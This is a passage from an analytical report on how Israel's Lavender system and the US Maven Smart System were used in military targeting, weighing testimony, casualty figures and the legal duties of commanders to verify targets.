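The army denies using any such system, but one of its officers had described a very similar one in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The officer, who headed the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said the software finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. It isn't certain that he meant Lavender. He said the army first used the software in May 2021, which is consistent with Dwoskin's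 report that developers built Lavender in 2020, but not with Abraham's report that they built it for the current war.

Abraham's account of "Where's Daddy?" relies entirely on unnamed officers, and the IDF does not mention the system in its April 2024 reply or its later, longer statement. The officers say it tracks people from Lavender's list and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters his family home. An alert can be out of date by the time of the strike. One officer described a man whom analysts believed to be at home at 8 p.m., but who had moved to another house with his family before the air force bombed the first one at 3 a.m. The officer said two other families with children were in the bombed building.

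Another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had dropped. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision, and said nobody at a high level made such decisions. The IDF says an operational commander approves every strike, but it does not describe officers adding people to a tracking system.

### Where the four best-known claims come from

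Four widely repeated claims about Lavender all come from Abraham's article, for which he interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war. He and his editors shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) reported, so the Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation.

| Claim | Who or what it rests on | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A score from 1 to 100 for almost every resident | Unnamed officers | Whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance |
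| About 37,000 people on the list | Four of the six officers | How many of them the army attacked |
| Errors in about 10% of cases | A hand check of several hundred names | Who did the checking, and what they counted as correct |
| Approval in about 20 seconds | One officer describing his own work | How long other officers took |

The claim that Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to be a militant has the best support. Three people told Dwoskin that it did, and she lists some of the same clues as Abraham, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

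At its longest, the list had 37,000 people on it. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number changed all the time, "because it depends on where you set the bar". When commanders defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to propose police officers and civil defence workers. Israel estimated at the time that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. Members of Islamic Jihad would account for some of the difference between that estimate and the length of the list.

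The 10% comes from a random sample that intelligence staff checked by hand about two weeks into the war. They found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and the army then approved its sweeping use. With a sample of 300, chance alone could put that figure off by only three or four percentage points. There is much more uncertainty about what counted as "right". Abraham writes in one passage that the staff checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, but in another he takes the result to mean that 10% of the people on the list did not belong to Hamas's military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a civil defence worker could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included such workers under the label "Hamas operative". If the staff checking the sample used the same loose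 label, they would have counted those civilians as correct, and the share of wrong targets was higher than 10%.

The 10% figure also does not cover what came later. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, among whom mistakes were generally more common. Officers said that after strikes on junior suspects, the army no longer checked whether it had killed the intended man, so it had no way to correct its estimate. The figure is nevertheless now commonly treated as a fact about the system. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a 2026 paper on AI and authoritarian practices, lists "a 10% identification error margin" among the features that make Lavender dangerous.

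### What a 20-second check could verify

B., the officer who spoke of 20 seconds, said he used them to check from the voice that the target was a man. The army assumed that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women, so a woman's voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake. If the voice was male, B. said, he had permission to bomb, subject to an estimate of civilian harm. The 20 seconds therefore covers one check by one officer, not the whole time from a name appearing on the list to a bomb falling.

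The check could catch only mistakes involving women, such as when a militant's wife was now using his phone. It would miss the mistake if his brother or son had the phone, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind. It also could not distinguish a fighter from a man with the same name, a police officer who often talked to fighters, or someone who had left Hamas years before. To find those mistakes, B. would have needed to listen to what the man said, look for recent evidence of who was carrying the phone, and find out where the software had got its information. He told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

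The short check may have resulted from the review protocol rather than from automation bias. B. said he reviewed dozens of targets a day. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, so unless his other duties filled the day, he had time to do more. He says the protocol didn't require more. An officer who completely distrusted Lavender could have followed the same protocol and also spent 20 seconds on each target.

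B.'s other remarks are better evidence that he trusted the software. "It has proven itself," he said, adding that he had far more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B. had himself lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." These remarks express both a belief that machines are more objective than people and the relief that researchers call moral buffering. He may have been right that a grieving colleague would have judged worse. One officer's recollection can't show how common his attitude was, and *Black Box Warfare* found that Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes based on information from a system than on information from human officers.

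### "Simply a database"

The Guardian published the IDF's April 2024 reply as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The IDF called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" and said that, under its directives, analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful. It also denied using AI to identify militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist".

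The IDF's account of its targeting software is the clearest real case of neutral framing, partly because the IDF had earlier described the software very differently. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that in late 2023 the IDF was advertising how fast the Gospel produced targets and said it was using AI to select many of them in real time. By June 2024 the IDF was saying that neither the Gospel nor Lavender can "select or generate targets on their own". The earlier language may have been loose publicity, since a spokesperson could boast that the system "produces" targets even if an analyst has to approve every suggestion. But someone who read only the later statement would not guess that a chief of staff had credited the system with 100 targets a day.

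Lavender could be a database, as the army says, and also rank residents by suspicion, as the officers say, because a database can store scores. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an attempt to reconcile the two accounts, suggests that Lavender is a store of intelligence with a layer showing people of interest, which the software fills in automatically according to criteria that people have set. The army would then also be right that it is "not a list of confirmed military operatives", since a high score doesn't confirm that someone is a militant. But the army's denial of any prediction can't easily be reconciled with the officers' account, because an estimate of how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction. In its longer statement, the IDF neither repeats that denial nor mentions scores.

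The army mostly describes its rules for human checks, while the officers mostly describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the rules or commanders relaxed them. Dwoskin's sources say commanders did relax them. Two people told her that analysts originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. "In the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half ..." another person told her. "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work." A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all.

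The IDF's statement, last updated in October 2026, describes the regulations "in force", so it is unclear what they required in October 2023. It does say without qualification that an analyst always identifies the target, which contradicts the soldier's account whatever the rules were. Publishing the 2023 procedure and the number of Lavender's candidates that analysts rejected would help greatly to settle the matter. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without full access to the systems, but argues that the evidence points to an army that used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

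### Arguments inside the intelligence service

Israeli officers had argued about the quality of this intelligence for years before the war. Dwoskin spoke to more than a dozen people who knew the systems and obtained internal documents. According to two former senior leaders, an internal audit found that some Arabic-language software misinterpreted important slang. Hamas operatives often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. Such errors can conceal a bomb-maker or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

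Three people told Dwoskin that Unit 8200 had also cut its Arabic specialists, who might have noticed such problems, and removed several leaders who seemed to resist AI. By October 2023, according to one of them, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice as many as a decade earlier. The unit reportedly lost expertise by letting skilled people go, a different danger from the one raised in the interviews in the previous section, that analysts lose their skill through lack of practice.

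Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. "I'm not even sure the person preparing the report knew the difference," a former senior official said. This complicates the reassurance that a commander always decides. Some commanders might have asked harder questions about a software finding, as the British officials in the Turing study did, but they could not tell from the reports which findings came from software.

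Two former senior commanders went further and said the emphasis on AI was a significant reason why Hamas's attack surprised Israel. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Former commanders may have a motive to blame the people who replaced their methods, and armies also ignored good warnings before they had AI. The IDF told Dwoskin that, if anything, its tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate, but it gave her no figures to test either claim.

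Soldiers also objected to the software that estimated civilian harm. One told Dwoskin that his unit used it for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were in the district by counting the phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, a green light appeared and the case could go to a commander. The count missed small children, who had no phones, and anyone whose phone battery was flat. Abraham's sources describe a similar method, in which a house that normally held ten people counted as holding five once half the neighbourhood had left. One of them said the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. A district average is a poor guide to how many people are in one building, especially when people who have fled other homes are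 crowding into those still standing.

### Deference to software or orders from above

These reports suggest two explanations for the pace of the bombing. Analysts may have approved the software's candidates because they trusted it too much. Or commanders may have knowingly accepted a certain level of error and civilian death, and the analysts carried out that policy. Kahn and colleagues favour the second explanation in a footnote to their West Point study. They write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

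They call the controversy beyond the scope of their paper and cite only Dwoskin, whose article partly supports them. She reports that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours, which suggests that B.'s 20 seconds was not typical. But she also reports that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male, as B. described.

Kahn and colleagues have a stronger case about the commanders, and some of the best support for it comes from Abraham's sources. B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets and that the army lowered the threshold when it ran short. According to B., commanders at one stage cut the number of civilians that a strike on a junior militant was allowed to kill from 15 to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", and later raised it again. (The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses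 each strike individually.) If he is right, the commanders' orders changed the number of strikes while the software stayed the same. Officers also said that they still investigated senior targets carefully. One defended relying on the machine for junior militants because they weren't worth the manpower, even at the risk of attacking the wrong person. That sounds like a decision about priorities by someone who knew the software made mistakes.

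Short checks also appear to have been a choice. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre. If each had spent eight hours a day on half-hour reviews, they could have checked all 37,000 names in about eight days. They had other work, and reviews soon go out of date when people keep moving house and changing phones. Still, commanders could have had many more half-hour checks if they had accepted fewer strikes.

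Deference may still have played a part, because commanders can also trust software too much. The army reportedly stopped requiring fuller checks after one sample of Lavender's output came out 90% correct. If senior officers concluded from this that nine in ten people on the list were fighters, and still believed it after lowering the threshold, they relied on Lavender more than the evidence warranted. That misjudgment would have affected thousands of targets, even if every analyst below them privately had doubts.

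Testimony can't separate these explanations much further. Officers are good witnesses to the rules they worked under, the pressure on them and the shortcuts they took, especially when people in two investigations describe the same male-only check. But they can't supply an error rate if nobody examined the results, and each of them saw only part of the operation. People who regret what they did may also be more willing to talk, which would make their experience look more common than it was. Documents are scarcer. The Associated Press examined internal company information and found that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI tools nearly 200 times as much as in the week before the Hamas attack (Fortune, 2025). That shows how much the military's use of commercial AI grew, but not how analysts treated the names on Lavender's list.

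The army's own records could provide better evidence. Dated orders would show whether analysts skipped checks that the rules required. Logs of their decisions would show what happened when commanders lowered the threshold. If the change raised the number of wrong candidates from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100, for example, analysts who were really checking should have rejected many more, while those who deferred would have kept approving nearly everything. The most useful comparison would be with junior suspects nominated by human analysts, if reviewers had the same discretion over those names. Spending only 20 seconds on each of them too would suggest that haste or policy explains the short checks better than trust in machines, whereas spending half an hour would make deference much more likely.

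It is even harder to know what the army would have done without the software. Much of the early bombing did not depend on Lavender. According to +972 Magazine, about half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were what the army calls power targets, such as high-rises and public buildings, and the reported approval to rely on Lavender came more than a week later. The army had also already decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. But officers recalled that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets of military value within weeks. This time, two people told Dwoskin, the Gospel refilled the target bank and the campaign continued without a break. That fits Shereshevsky's argument that finding targets faster removes a practical limit on war. So does one officer's nickname for Lavender's junior suspects, "garbage targets". But the policy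 and the software changed within weeks of each other, so nobody can tell from these accounts how many deaths to attribute to each.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On that view, it hardly matters whether analysts believed the list, because it was used to justify each strike. The army may not have needed AI to find such justifications. An intelligence officer who had worked on strikes against high-rises in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that there was always a floor with some link to Hamas. Testing Daniel's argument would require knowing whether the army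 left a building alone after an analyst rejected it as a target, or looked for another reason to bomb it.

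## Reports from the US military's Maven system

The US military began Project Maven in April 2017. The project's budget is secret, and for years reporters could not learn about it through freedom-of-information requests. Most of what outsiders know comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed hundreds of people for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) praises its neutrality but notes that readers may wonder whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

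### From drone video to a shared map

Maven began as a way to watch drone video, because US forces were filming far more than people could look at. In an interview published as *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, wanted software to do some of the watching. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, and the demonstration helped win over the deputy defence secretary.

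The software's first deployment, to a base in Somalia at the end of 2017, went badly. It judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it labelled almost everything. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the analysts found this distracting and very quickly stopped using the software. According to Kraus, they disconnected it. The project then sent someone who understood drone analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark objects with boxes or blobs, since a blob might hide a weapon on a man's shoulder.

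The analysts started using the software again, and during a live raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had seen. This changed some sceptics' minds, although more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. One success is little evidence of a system's error rate, and the analysts who had unplugged the software seem to have judged it fairly.

Google, which had supplied some of the early algorithms, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Palantir then built what became the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines detections from video with other intelligence. By 2026 it took in 179 data feeds. Its first test with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write. The corps used it much more after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. At first the models could not handle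 snow or Russian tanks, so the Americans collected new satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight.

The corps passed possible targets to Ukrainian forces, 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. It called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was itself fighting Russia. From the start, Pentagon officials had presented Maven as an intelligence tool, far removed from targeting, but *Point, click, destroy*, a magazine review of Manson's book, says that its purpose was always to speed up finding and attacking targets. General Chris Donahue, who led the corps's work for Ukraine, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system.

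Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its units. Most users probably never work on targeting. The Marines, for example, also use a Maven application to file routine situation reports.

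### Clicking "accept"

Manson found that the developers of the Maven Smart System counted six points in their decision cycle where people had taken part. With the software, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and the human role was becoming supervisory at one. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, so the division of work may have changed since.

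She also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea of why the software had flagged them (GZERO Media, 2026). This sounds like automation bias, but a high rate of agreement could also mean that the system was usually right.

The analysts in Somalia could compare every label with the video underneath it, and they stopped using the software after they saw it fail. The targeter had much less to check against, and volunteers in the experiments were easiest to mislead when they were in the same position.

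Cukor was an intelligence officer, but Manson says much of his effort went into bypassing the intelligence staff and delivering AI straight to operations. In the targeting cycle described earlier, an intelligence analyst decides what a building is used for, and operations staff work from her conclusion. If software sends candidate targets directly to the people planning attacks, it may take over part of the analyst's job without influencing her judgment. Training analysts to question the software could then miss the planners who most need that training.

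### What the speed figures measure

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat it from earlier research on the corps, which Probasco also studies in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). The claim compares two wars 19 years apart, so the difference includes the effect of everything else that changed in that time. When US forces seized Kandahar airport in Afghanistan after the September 2001 attacks, Cukor was keeping the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables. Shared digital records would have saved many people time even without AI.

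The comparison also does not count mistakes. If the two teams handled the same number of targets, staff time per target fell by 99%. That reduction would do no harm if staff only spent less time retyping coordinates, but it could if they also spent less time reading the original reports.

A newer claim is that language models raised Maven's output from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Manson attributes it to one official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. Summaries of what the official said differ. GZERO Media writes that the system could "process" 5,000 targets a day, while *Point, click, destroy* says the United States can "identify and hit" that many. AIChief, a news site, writes that the capacity to strike rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then, with language models, to as many as 5,000. Processing 5,000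 targets is very different from hitting them, because people might reject thousands of the records a system processes, and hitting that many targets also takes thousands of weapons.

The strike counts from Iran are well below 5,000 a day. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by Manson's recollection, about 6,000 in the first ten days, an average of 600 a day. So the official's figure is best read as a claim about what the software could handle. Manson also says that the language models speed up the steps between a detection and a decision but do not find targets in images.

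Twenty people working eight hours each could spend a combined total of about 36 minutes checking each of the 267 points of interest from the corps's busiest day, but less than two minutes checking each of 5,000 targets. A large headquarters has many more than 20 people, so these are not estimates of what happened in Iran. Manson believes that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding, but the available figures don't measure it.

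### How accurate the detections are

Published accuracy figures mostly concern older versions, and they conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Manson, who also reports that most detections in Somalia were wrong, gives much lower figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an Intercept article, she reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%.

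Some of this spread is expected, since the models work best on landscapes like those in their training images. It may also reflect different definitions of accuracy. "80% accurate" could mean that 80% of labels were right or that the software found 80% of the vehicles, and neither measures how often a vehicle it found belonged to an enemy. The reported figures also don't cover the language models, which would make different kinds of mistakes, such as leaving a source's doubts out of a summary.

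### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out whether Maven changed the harm to civilians. Shabibi wrote the analysis for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, which published it in November 2026. The Intercept published it the same day under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's summary, except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the two rows above them.

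| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The greater number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. This estimate is based on the earlier death rate, at which 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

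The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap between the two rates at least this large about one time in four.

The count of deaths is also uncertain. Airwars relies largely on local reports, and its totals have long been far higher than the military's. In February 2020, soon after the period Shabibi studied, it estimated that between 71 and 139 civilians had been killed since 2007, while US Africa Command admitted to two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). A later Airwars summary, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a range of 91 to 167, counting only incidents that the US confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair. But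 Shabibi's minimums add up to 104 for just four years, so his analysis must use a broader definition or newer records. A change in how well local people could report deaths might account for part of the increase.

The number of strikes could have risen because Maven found more targets, as Shereshevsky's argument about faster targeting would predict. But US policy changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Somalia also elected a new president in early 2017, and an adviser told The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* that he gave the Pentagon a "blank check"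 on when and where to strike. (Africa Command maintains that it coordinates strikes with the Somali government.)

Reported civilian deaths had also started before the software could have had much effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that Amnesty International investigated strikes in October and November 2017 and says they killed five civilians. Africa Command rejects Amnesty's findings. Monthly strike counts would be more informative than two-year totals. If strikes climbed from the spring of 2017 and then levelled off, the new rules would be the likelier cause. A second jump when analysts started using Maven again would point to the software.

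Perhaps the biggest problem with the comparison is that analysts stopped using Maven for a time. Shabibi dates the "after" period from the software's arrival, but it was disconnected for part of that period, and any strikes in those months belong with the strikes made without AI. It is unclear how long the break lasted, and the military keeps secret which later strikes used Maven. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that secrecy makes firm conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible".

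Shabibi's most defensible conclusion is that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair answer to people who say it did. Asked about the analysis, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". One member of the Maven team has argued that ten Afghan civilians killed in a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul, which was carried out without Maven, would have lived if the project had not been delayed. This is possible, since people watching video do make terrible mistakes. In one Somalia strike under the looser rules, a US task force mistook a woman and child for a man, according to an Intercept investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center (2023). But such errors don't show that software would have prevented them.

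The headlines go further than that conclusion by suggesting that AI caused the deaths. Testing that would require comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The military has the records to do this, but outsiders are getting less information than before. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, but had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

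### The strike near Barisha

Maven reportedly played a specific part in a strike in October 2019 near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. They had bought coffee and were eating pumpkin seeds, he later told the American broadcaster NPR.

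Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on Barakat and his friends. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off Barakat's right arm, and partly disabled his other hand. The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

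The software was accurate by the usual measure, because it detected a vehicle that was really there. Shabibi doesn't say that it labelled the people inside as enemies, so a person apparently inferred that during a night raid. If so, this was not automation bias in the strict sense, because the commander didn't accept a false output.

Yet the software probably made a difference. Without the detection, the Americans might never have noticed the men, or might have noticed them later and had longer to see where they were going. The same ability to spot what people overlook had won over sceptics in Somalia. The software could present a commander with a decision without giving him anything that would help him make it well.

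Much remains unknown, including how the detection appeared on the screen, whether an analyst examined the vehicle before the attack, and how much time anyone had. These details would help show whether the display, the rules or the commander's judgment was at fault. Barakat could hardly have asked about them, since he had no way of knowing that software was involved.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first day, making the assault nearly twice the size of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*. By early April, they had struck more than 12,000.

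Admiral Cooper of US Central Command, who insisted that humans make the final decisions, said that AI tools could turn work that took hours or days into seconds. He did not name the tools, but Manson has reported separately that they were the Maven Smart System and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. A spokesperson for the command told her that AI was helping to generate "points of interest", the phrase used earlier for targets in Ukraine. Other defence officials have described a larger role, saying that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

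These statements show that US forces used AI in targeting on a large scale, but not how much of the speed came from it. Manson says that hitting 1,000 targets in a day isn't necessarily the result of AI. A country that starts a war when it chooses can prepare much of its target list beforehand. Cooper's reference to "seconds" also doesn't show which steps became faster, and matching a weapon to an approved target that quickly is very different from deciding that quickly what a building is.

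On the first morning, US forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Baker (2026) reports in *Kill Chain* that the strike killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. Other accounts put the toll between just over 150 and nearly 200. Within days, much of the public argument was about whether Claude had selected the school. Baker considers this the wrong question because the targeting ran on Maven, which hardly anyone was discussing.

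RUSI attributes the strike to faulty historical data. It calls this a human error, caused by careless checking of target intelligence and probably made worse by cuts to the military's arrangements for limiting civilian harm. It adds that AI tools were "almost certainly" involved in tracking or modelling the target or in choosing the weapon. RUSI infers this from how widely US forces use such tools and does not identify a tool or say what it did, so this evidence does not show what part software played in the choice of the school.

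The software could have mattered in several ways. It might have proposed the building as a target because of an old database entry, or it might only have helped to plan an attack on a target that people had chosen years before. Or it might have held recent images showing a school but not flagged them. In that case, better software could have saved the children, which is the kind of benefit Maven's supporters promise.

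Software could have made reviewers less careful even if the strike was a human error. An analyst may be less likely to question an outdated entry if it appears on the same map as drone video from that morning. No direct evidence shows that this happened at Minab.

Some people have told Manson that systems like Maven could make such questions easier to answer, because they tag every piece of data and let others trace it. If that is true of the data on the Minab target, investigators with access to the system should be able to find out how old the entry was, who opened it before the strike and whether anyone had looked at a recent picture of the building.

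## Who answers for a wrong target under law and oversight rules

Even if investigators find out who last opened the file on a target such as the school in Minab, they still have to decide what that person was required to do. In a hypothetical case, software flags a warehouse as a weapons store because trucks visit it at night. An analyst nominates it, a lawyer raises no objection and a commander approves it. The trucks were there for the harvest, and the strike kills five workers loading grain. Everyone in the chain honestly believed that the warehouse was a lawful target.

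### What the law requires before a strike

The main rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must take precautions, such as choosing weapons that minimize civilian harm and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also respect the proportionality rule described earlier. An attack can meet one of these requirements and still violate another. If the warehouse had held two old rifles, the analyst would have been right about it, but killing five workers to destroy them would almost certainly have been excessive.

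The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol. But Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify is probably also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

An army's duty to take precautions depends on what is "feasible", which states generally take to mean practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf reads this as requiring an army to take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, such as slower operations or missed targets. Most rules of war don't allow this kind of weighing. For instance, a state can't justify deliberately attacking civilians by arguing that stopping would put it at too great a military disadvantage.

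Most legal writing on these tools focuses on the person using them. Wolf argues that the duty to verify also covers earlier decisions, including whether to use software and which features count as signs of a target. In the invented case, someone decided months before the strike that night-time truck traffic suggests weapons. If nobody checked how often such traffic comes from farming, verification had failed before the analyst saw the flag.

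He also points out that target lists add a step. A soldier who meets an armed fighter only has to judge what kind of person he is facing. A system like Lavender reportedly classifies someone from data, and the army must then find that particular person. If the classification is right 90% of the time, the army finds the right person 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 81% of strikes will hit a genuine target who was on the list. A strike can hit the wrong target even when the list is right, if the location is wrong. During the Kosovo war in 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building.

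On Wolf's reading, the choice of threshold can also be a legal precaution. In the earlier hypothetical search of 100,000 buildings, raising the threshold from middle to high removed 891 false flags but made the software miss 300 more weapons stores. The less an army checks the software's list, the stronger the legal case for accepting those missed targets.

### When a commander may rely on a score

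Courts judge a commander's decision on the information available at the time, not with hindsight. When a UN tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo, it said the test for proportionality was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander test. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes the standard as what a trained and competent commander, acting in good faith, would decide in similar conditions. Courts and lawyers apply much the same test to a commander's belief that a target is military. A commander can therefore be wrong about a target without having broken the law, but only if her belief was reasonable.

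No treaty specifies what score makes a commander's belief about a target reasonable. She can't rely on the system's overall accuracy, because most of its flags could be wrong even if that figure is high. She could ask how often its flags have proved right in farming districts, and whether any evidence for the current flag comes from outside the system. If she has a week to decide and doesn't ask, it is hard to see how she has done everything feasible. She has much less time when a rocket launcher is about to fire, but if she can see it on video, she doesn't need the score nearly as much.

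Dorsey argues that the duty of precaution extends to the last phase of the targeting cycle, when staff assess a strike's results and use them to plan later ones. Israeli officers said that the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior suspects. If so, its commanders had less and less reason to trust Lavender's scores, even if their first sample had justified some trust.

Ignoring software can also count against a commander under the law. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and make their forces use the available technical means to identify targets. If a tool shows children entering a building every morning, a commander who never checks the tool may be acting unreasonably.

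Common practice influences what seems reasonable. If every headquarters accepts the top of the list after a glance, a defence lawyer can say that any reasonable commander would have done so. A court could reply that the practice itself is unreasonable, but it would need evidence of how the tool performs. Dorsey and Bo argue that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can all distort oversight, so a procedure that looks sound on paper could work badly. Their legal argument is strongest where those effects are large, and the experiments show that they vary widely in size.

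### From the supplier to the state

The duty to verify applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, so it doesn't directly bind the company that built the software. The company has to meet its contract and whatever safety rules its government imposes. Victims will find it very hard to sue, at least in the United States. After the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court threw out both claims because they arose from combat. In other cases, a US supplier that built equipment to the government's precise specifications has a defence only if it warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. A company that knew its software confused harvests with arms deliveries should therefore have told the government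 in writing.

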